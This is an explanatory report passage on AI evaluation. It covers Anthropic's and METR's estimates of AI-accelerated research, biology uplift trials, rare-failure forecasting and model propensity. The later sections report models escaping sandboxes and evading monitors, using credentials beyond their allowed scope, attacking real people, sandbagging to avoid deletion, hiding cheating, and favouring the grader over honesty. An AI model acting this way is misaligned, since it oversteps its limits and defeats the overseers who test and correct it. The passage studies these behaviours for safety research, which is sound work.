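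Lastly, Anthropic checked several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than people first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, which is the kind of help METR thought could greatly accelerate progress while people stayed in charge. Anthropic acknowledges that it looked mainly at positive claims. Contributions that nobody noticed could not raise the estimate, though many modest ones could add up to a large effect.

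Together, these reasons make it fairly unlikely that AI had doubled Anthropic's pace by April. They are much weaker evidence about how fast the company would progress with Mythos Preview's help.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026. By Cotra's account, its threshold for dramatic acceleration has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects that capabilities are progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
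- This is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs.

Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline makes the threshold harder to reach, but the rest of the wording makes it easier. Expected acceleration now counts, which partly compensates for the index's delay. AI also only has to be a plausible cause, so a developer can't stay below the threshold merely by arguing that something else is the likelier explanation.

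Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models up to 15 July. The company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, partly because its most concrete tests were saturating.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the confidential version was closer to the threshold, at just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the acceleration might plausibly exceed a factor of 2. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, based on figures in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The difference of 0.03 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in any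 of these measurements, but it determines whether the result falls below the threshold.

METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the cut-off date. If research is accelerating, the same delay covers more progress. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had already complained about the one-month lag in Anthropic's report, which he thought would have seemed fine a year earlier.

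### METR's assessment

The review came out of a longer investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

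METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On the AECI, the models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

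With other developers' models included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier values may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an artefact. Its other explanation is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the lower figure misleading. The estimate mainly covers tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it's unclear how well the finding applies to more complex real-world work.

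The new data helped with a question Anthropic had left open in April, which was whether the bend would last. In the invented example above, the next model should score 142 if the old pace resumed after a one-off jump, but 154 if the faster pace continued. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He was surprised that so many observers, including METR's own team, were surprised. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

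Readers can't check the most important parts of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter, but outsiders could have debated them.

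METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Its reasons for the 80 percent figure are redacted. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, doesn't explain the change. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

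Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50 percent, which would lower that figure to about 1.4. He argues that if AI lets researchers produce ideas faster, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments to test those ideas. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46 percent. Part of this disagreement is about definitions, since Anthropic might not have bought the extra computing power without AI's help. The policy's second condition contrasts automation with growth in computing power, and it's unclear how growth prompted by automation would count.

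Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, believes Anthropic has crossed the July threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra also thinks the productivity gain needed to sustain a doubling has grown to about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from the newest internal models. If their figure is roughly right and AI did cause most of a doubling, Anthropic's April estimate that this would take about 40-fold productivity was much too high. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

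A better slope ratio cannot resolve any of these disputes. A pace of 1.9 times the old one looks the same on the index whether it comes from AI doing the research, more computing power for experiments or a few unusually good human ideas. The ratio also doesn't show whether the pace will rise further. Yet the right response depends on both the cause and the future pace. Tadepalli argues that his account favours regulations that restrict computing power for research, whereas a burst of human ideas might need no new safeguard.

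## What scores omit about users, settings and scale

A benchmark score contains no information about a model's deployment context, which is who uses the model, how often, and with what tools, permissions, safeguards and oversight. The score is the same whether the user is a student or a trained virologist, whether the model can only write text or can also run commands on a company's network, and whether people use it a thousand or a billion times. When Anthropic asked how much its models were speeding up research, it could question the people who used them, but a developer assessing misuse has to judge what strangers will do with a model.

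### What the user already has

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares reaching a harmful outcome to climbing a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials and staff. Everyone starts with some rungs in place. A model can add more by explaining a method or finding an error in a plan, but it can't supply enriched uranium or a laboratory. A state weapons programme stuck on one design problem may therefore gain more from a model than a novice who has few of these resources, even though the model's score is the same in both cases.

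Benchmark scores don't measure users' intent, but the risk depends on how many people ask questions intending to cause harm. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask the same question about a virus and get the same correct answer.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's success at a task over the resources they would otherwise have, so it also depends on those resources. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The models helped on seven of eight sets of biology tasks. The exception was a virology design task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Participants scored 58 percent without models and 53 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the key paper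 already gave participants the help a model would have provided.

### From expert-level scores to a real laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from the Virology Capabilities Test in the experts' own specialties (Luca Righetti, METR, 2026). According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a later model, this test measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". A person still has to get the knowledge out of the model, recognise whether it is right and apply it by hand.

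Zhang and colleagues tested the first two of these steps with models from the same period as o3. Access to models multiplied the novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28 percent, while those without models scored 5 percent and experts without models scored 22 percent. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other question sets that had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The sample was also small, with only ten participants answering the written questions.

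Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49 percent and the assisted novices scored 25 percent. A benchmark score can therefore overstate what a user will achieve, even when the whole task is done on paper. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, concluded from the study that model capability alone does not determine risk.

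Laboratory work adds further obstacles. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and were told the goal of each task, but they had no instructions and no help from staff. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

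The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), which was not a significant difference. The trial found no significant difference on any individual task either, though the group with models did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without.

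Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ from those on the question sets. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Over the study, the group with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the other group increasingly thought that models would have helped.

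### What the trial leaves open

With only nine completions in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 12 percent, and a trial of this size would have detected the change only about 36 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around much higher completion rates, 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them.

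The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in a further analysis. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, at least for these users and models.

Later models may help more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks, concentrating on a step that required only computer analysis: choosing the right materials and method for one of the tasks. The original coding counted 56 of the 60 participants with models as having chosen the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began the hands-on work with a choice that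 could succeed, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. Those 29 may have been more able than the others, so the figure could be too high for novices in general. Still, it suggests that bad advice, as well as poor lab technique, held people back. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better.

Users may also get better at working with models. Participants received four hours of general training in using models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because other companies may build tools that make the models easier to use in a laboratory.

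The trial also provides little evidence about skilled users. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and may need help with only one difficult step. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, points out that it directly tested a single threat, novices doing laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Testing whether models help teams of experts with new designs would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established protocol to measure success against.

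Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt. Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some tasks. The models also ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. A participant who succeeded in the trial might therefore still have been unable to make a weapon.

Even a direct measurement of uplift does not translate directly into an estimate of risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the wet-lab trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high. The first trial found no significant difference but was still useful, because learning its results and one another's forecasts brought the forecasters' estimates of biological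 risk much closer together.

Such studies are hard to fit into a release schedule. Four new frontier models appeared while this study was running. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Righetti therefore regards skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean for real users, with quick tests of each model in between. His proposal requires that developers can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do once they have published a model's weights.

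### Tools, permissions and safeguards

A model's permissions determine what its mistakes can lead to. Suppose an office assistant misreads an invoice. If the assistant can only draft payments, an employee may catch the error. If it can also send them, the money may be gone before anyone looks. A benchmark for reading invoices gives the same score in both cases.

A score for a dangerous ability such as hacking doesn't measure how well the model is isolated. CSIS describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models needed considerable skill to do this, but they also needed a route to the internet, which the isolation was supposed to block.

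Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for frontier models, whose abilities depend on prompts, connected tools and the systems other companies build around them. They add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their products.

Safeguards affect how much of a model's ability a malicious user can use. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and found that the estimated cost of defeating their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. Two models with the same capability score can therefore pose very different risks of misuse. Safeguards that seem adequate may also do little in practice. In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90 percent of the participants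 who used models gave no indication that the safeguards had caused them difficulty.

### How often, and how bad

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, first published in January 2026, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most have the same gaps, even though they test directly for harmful outputs. Of the 210, 81 percent test only risks that their designers defined in advance, often with a fixed list of prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of familiar risks, and only two look for risks that nobody had foreseen. About two-thirds test single, isolated exchanges, although people often talk to a model at length. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as signs of a trend.

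The pass/fail rates used in 79 percent of these benchmarks are shares of the test prompts, which the designers chose, and real users may send some kinds of request far more often than others. The review proposes a correction:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The review applies its formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The products it prints for violence and sexual content don't match the formula, so the last column below gives all four products recalculated from the review's inputs.

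| Type of request | Refusal rate | Requests per million queries | Requests answered per million queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | about 9,000 |

The refusal rates are all above 80 percent, but the estimated exposure differs across categories by a factor of about 800. Most of that difference comes from how often people make each type of request. If the model refused 95 percent of requests in every category, then per million queries it would still answer 25 requests about self-harm and about 3,000 for sexual content. These estimates are rough because WildChat's users may not resemble another company's customers, and real requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the test prompts.

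The harm a model does depends on how severe its failures are as well as how many people are exposed to them. Eleven answers that encourage self-harm could easily do more damage than 9,000 explicit stories. Pass/fail rates ignore these differences, so a model that insults ten users in a thousand gets the same 1 percent failure rate as one that recommends a dangerous drug dose to ten in a thousand. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by citing, for example, earlier research or an industry standard.

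To show how a benchmark could include both frequency and severity, the reviewers built one about American teenagers who ask chatbots for help with their mental health. They used experts' judgements to give its four levels of severity weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so ten responses at the second level count as much as one equally poor response at the highest. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave responses below the "good" standard 12.5 percent of the time. But the reviewers assume that OpenAI's chatbot has 59 percent of the teenage users and Anthropic's has 3 percent. They list 46,200 monthly interactions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5, and estimate that the potential harm is about 14 times as great for GPT-5.6 Sol.

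This estimate is illustrative and doesn't count actual injuries. The reviewers had to assume how often teenagers ask for such help, and a language model graded the responses, matching an expert's judgement on 77 percent of 30 sampled items. The estimate still shows that a developer with more users can have a larger problem than a competitor whose model fails at the same rate. Frequency and severity both need estimates from outside the benchmark, and a full risk model needs several other estimates.

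### Failures too rare for the test

Scale matters even when a model passes every test. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer to 1 in 100,000 prompts, in both testing and use. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in n prompts is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n.

| Number of prompts | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
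| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 1,000 |

If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 uses, a test with 1,000 prompts would miss this failure 99 times out of 100, and the developer would report a failure rate of zero. Yet 100 million uses would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. With 95 percent confidence, a perfect result on 1,000 prompts rules out only failure rates above about 0.3 percent. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 300,000 failures.

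Testing with more prompts would help reveal rare failures, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while companies' models process billions a day. The paper presents a way to predict rare failures from a small test in which none occurred.

A model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every query in the test, either by sampling many answers or by computing the model's probability of giving a particular harmful answer. Each query then has a number, such as 0.0001, where an ordinary test would record only a pass.

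The greatest danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will probably include more effective ones. If p(n) is the probability for the most effective query expected among n, Jones and colleagues found that it approximately follows a power law:

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

A developer can forecast how often the most effective query will work at larger scale by fitting a trend to the ten highest probabilities in a test. Suppose the most effective of 100 queries works once in a million attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in a thousand. The exponent of the probability has halved, from −6 to −3. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the most effective of 10,000 should work about 3 percent of the time, and the most effective of 100,000 about 18 percent. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries, and had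 perhaps seen no failures, would learn that a serious failure was likely at larger scale.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86 percent of predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the sizes they tried. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some predictions must have been very far off. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

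Most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any useful answer. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers also gave fairly accurate predictions. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even if no single query works often, because many small chances add up.

The forecasts assume that later queries are like those in the test. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to refusals, or when thousands of people copy a published query that works. Jones and colleagues also checked predictions only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million uses is a 100,000-fold increase. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but nobody has confirmed this. They suggest that developers could update the forecasts with real queries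 after release, which would partly address both problems.

### Harms that no single answer reveals

Answers that are acceptable individually can cause harm collectively. Suppose thousands of investors ask the same model whether to sell a falling share, and it advises each of them to sell. The advice may be reasonable for any one investor, but if they all follow it, the price could collapse. The January review reports that tests with several interacting models have revealed this kind of herding, as well as biases that grow as models respond to one another. A benchmark that gives one model one prompt at a time can't detect either effect, however many prompts it contains.

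Institutions can also change how they work when they start relying on a model. The US Defense Department requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. CSIS recommends testing whether this judgment remains meaningful when AI ranks threats, proposes options and shortens the time for a decision. Testing only the model's recommendations could show that every one was defensible without revealing that officers had stopped checking them.

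## What a model can do and what it tends to do

Two equally capable models may differ in their propensity to do something harmful, meaning how often they do it, even with the same users, tools and safeguards. Suppose two AI office assistants both know how to get into a locked folder, and each needs a file from one. The first asks an employee for permission, while the second searches someone's email for the password. A benchmark for opening locked folders would give them the same score.

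Propensity is also distinct from reliability, which is how consistently a model succeeds when it tries. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured both when it told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitoring program watched the models' actions but did not read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the results, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs. When it tried to escape the sandbox with the weakest protection, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time. If both figures describe the same runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of them. A model that never refused but succeeded in 16 percent of its attempts would have the same overall rate, but Mythos 5.2 would be the more dangerous model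 if someone found a way around its refusals.

A model's propensity to take an action doesn't depend on its intention, meaning the aim behind the action. Two models that take passwords equally often have the same propensity to take them, even if one does it to finish its user's task and the other for some purpose of its own. Anthropic found certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing an independent goal. Evaluators can count such actions without knowing the aim behind them, but the aim matters for predicting behaviour in new situations. A model that breaks rules to finish its work will probably do so most when the work is hard, whereas one with a goal of its own might wait until nobody is watching.

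### A tendency that fell as ability rose

AISI's cyber tests in the summer of 2026 show how much models can differ in how often they take unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside the intended scope of the test. The institute ran seven models 122 times in total and, as Forkast reports, found such actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those to Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. That leaves one in the other six models' 79 runs, a rate of about 1 percent, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.

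A capability index can't reliably stand in for propensity, because the two don't always rise together. For example, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

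Over the same period, the models became more capable. Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, on every cyber test Anthropic reported for it. Mythos 5.2 then rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published software flaws, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, a version of the preceding model with stricter safeguards, on tasks with checkable answers. Models also became better at breaking out of a sandbox. Every model AISI had tested earlier got out unnoticed in fewer than 15 percent of its attempts.

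Capability scores alone would have led an assessor to expect the newer models to be more dangerous in this respect, but they used outside resources about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5. (The further drop from 3.3 to 3.1 percent means little, because even with 1,000 scenarios per model, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.8 points.) OpenAI reports a similar change. It tested whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did.

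These cases show that propensity can fall while capability rises, but they don't show that it usually will. Capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August 2026 risk assessment. A lower rate of misbehavior also doesn't guarantee a lower risk. If a new model misbehaves a twelfth as often but each incident does twelve times as much damage, the expected harm is the same.

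It is also unclear why the newer Claude models did better. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether its successors improved because of better training or because they detected the test.

### When a model recognises the test

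A rate measured in a test applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* treats test recognition as a problem of external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be lower than the rate in real use.

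The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3.1 percent of scenarios overall but never in a scenario that it recognises as a test. All of its misbehaviour then falls in the remaining scenarios, where the rate is 3.1 percent divided by the share that it failed to recognise:

| Scenarios recognised as tests | Rate of misbehaviour in the others |
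| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 15.5% |
| 96% | 77.5% |

This is the worst case. If recognition makes no difference to behaviour, the rate is 3.1 percent everywhere. The possible error is therefore small when recognition is rare and grows as recognition becomes more common, until the true rate could be almost anything.

The shares in the table come from real tests of Claude models, although they measure different things and none comes from the sandbox test that produced the 3.1 percent. The highest is from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of cases, the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's scenarios therefore rarely kept the model from suspecting a test. But the model may have considered the possibility without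 believing it, and the figure doesn't show whether the suspicion changed what the model did or how often it has the same suspicion during real work. If it suspected a test as often during real work, the suspicion would hardly distinguish tests from use, and its behaviour in tests would be a better guide to its behaviour in use.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an older model, Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 and 11 percent. An evaluator who relied on what the models wrote would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 recognized evaluations less often than its predecessor.

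Anthropic's measure of how often a model's choices are shaped by treating a situation as a test comes closer to what an assessor needs. Investigators reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43 percent of transcripts reached that level, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, but that Anthropic said little or nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct the measured rates for this effect without knowing its direction and size.

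Other experiments have directly changed a model's awareness of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. This suggests that ordinary tests make models look safer than they are. But *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that steering several openly available reasoning models toward or away from test awareness affected safety differently from model to model. A correction worked out for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

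A model's written reasoning is becoming a less useful way to check whether it suspects a test. AISI estimates that GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten work may also be able to recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had early access to Astra. According to Transformer, Apollo found that Astra wrote about being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and concluded that this made the test results less informative. The same caution applies to OpenAI's result of zero for Astra.

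Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss. During AISI's tests, Mythos 5 targeted real people after reasoning that they were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reached this conclusion with invalid arguments. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that is wrong about what is simulated could make the same mistake when deployed.

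### Doing worse on purpose

Recognizing a test can also affect capability results. The rule-out argument works only if the model did not hold back. IAPS describes an experiment in which a model worked out all the correct answers, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark model also underperformed in Apollo Research's tests to stay in use.

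Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a different case, reported in Anthropic's Claude Mythos system card. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so its score reflected neither its real ability nor the cheating.

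A model that holds back even slightly can mislead an assessor. Suppose a model can solve 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks but deliberately fails some and scores 38 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 in Epoch AI's formula, it would appear about 5 index points less capable, as if it could complete tasks only roughly half as long. Testers couldn't fix this by adding 12 percentage points to every model's score, because a model that tried its best needs no correction. Comparing the two models would make the one that held back look safer than it is.

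Evaluators can count open refusals and report them separately, but covert underperformance looks like inability. A low score alone therefore can't show whether a model was unable or unwilling to do the tasks.

Anthropic found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but an absence of detected cases offers only limited reassurance. Giving the model the same tasks with different stated purposes and comparing the scores would provide more convincing evidence. A large gap would be a sign that the model was holding back, although a model that held back under every description would show no gap.

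### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a program called a grader scores a model's outputs, and the model is rewarded for those that score well. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it could instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, and nobody can tell them apart by counting good and bad actions.

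Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. If the model ignores the grader's preferences, the copy that believes the grader rewards finishing should not break the promise more often than the other copy.

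Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run aimed at capabilities. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

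An ordinary honesty test resembles the honesty column, because a model that recognises the test will probably assume that the grader rewards honesty. In that column the late version looks better than the earlier one: it broke 9 percent of its promises, compared with 24 percent. But when the late version believed that the grader wanted the task finished, it broke more than twice as many promises as the earlier version did.

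The result has some limits. The documents reduced the earlier version's rate of broken promises under both conditions, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The saved versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests of harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, but its strength varied by test. When the researchers tested conflicts between other authorities, such as users and developers, the average preference changed little during training, which suggests that the run specifically increased deference to the grader.

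A separate experiment compared the openly available gpt-oss-120b with a copy trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted toward what the grader supposedly wanted by an average of 33 percentage points, and the copy by 86. Training that rewards one kind of cheating may therefore affect a model's behaviour well beyond the tests it learned to cheat on.

### Can benchmarks measure propensity?

If capability scores leave out propensity, the obvious remedy is to benchmark it too. Anthropic's sandbox test already does this, and it separates models that a capability index would group together. A rate of 39 percent on this test is a good reason to isolate a model more strictly or withhold credentials from it, whatever its Cybench score. Developers can also run such a test during training to see whether a change has helped.

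The number depends heavily on the scenarios. Suppose a model takes outside credentials in 1 percent of ordinary tasks and in 50 percent of tasks that it can't finish any other way. If 5 percent of the scenarios are of the second kind, its score is about 3.5 percent. If half of them are, it is 25.5 percent. Each figure applies to actual use only if users set the model tasks of the second kind about as often as the testers did. Reporting the two rates separately would let each customer work out the figure for its own mix of tasks.

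One tendency is also a poor guide to others. Opus 5.5 rarely used outside resources in the sandbox test, but Anthropic found that, in tests of agents without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. It handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but conversations about tracking and surveillance worse. An average over all these tests would hide such differences, as an average over hazard areas does.

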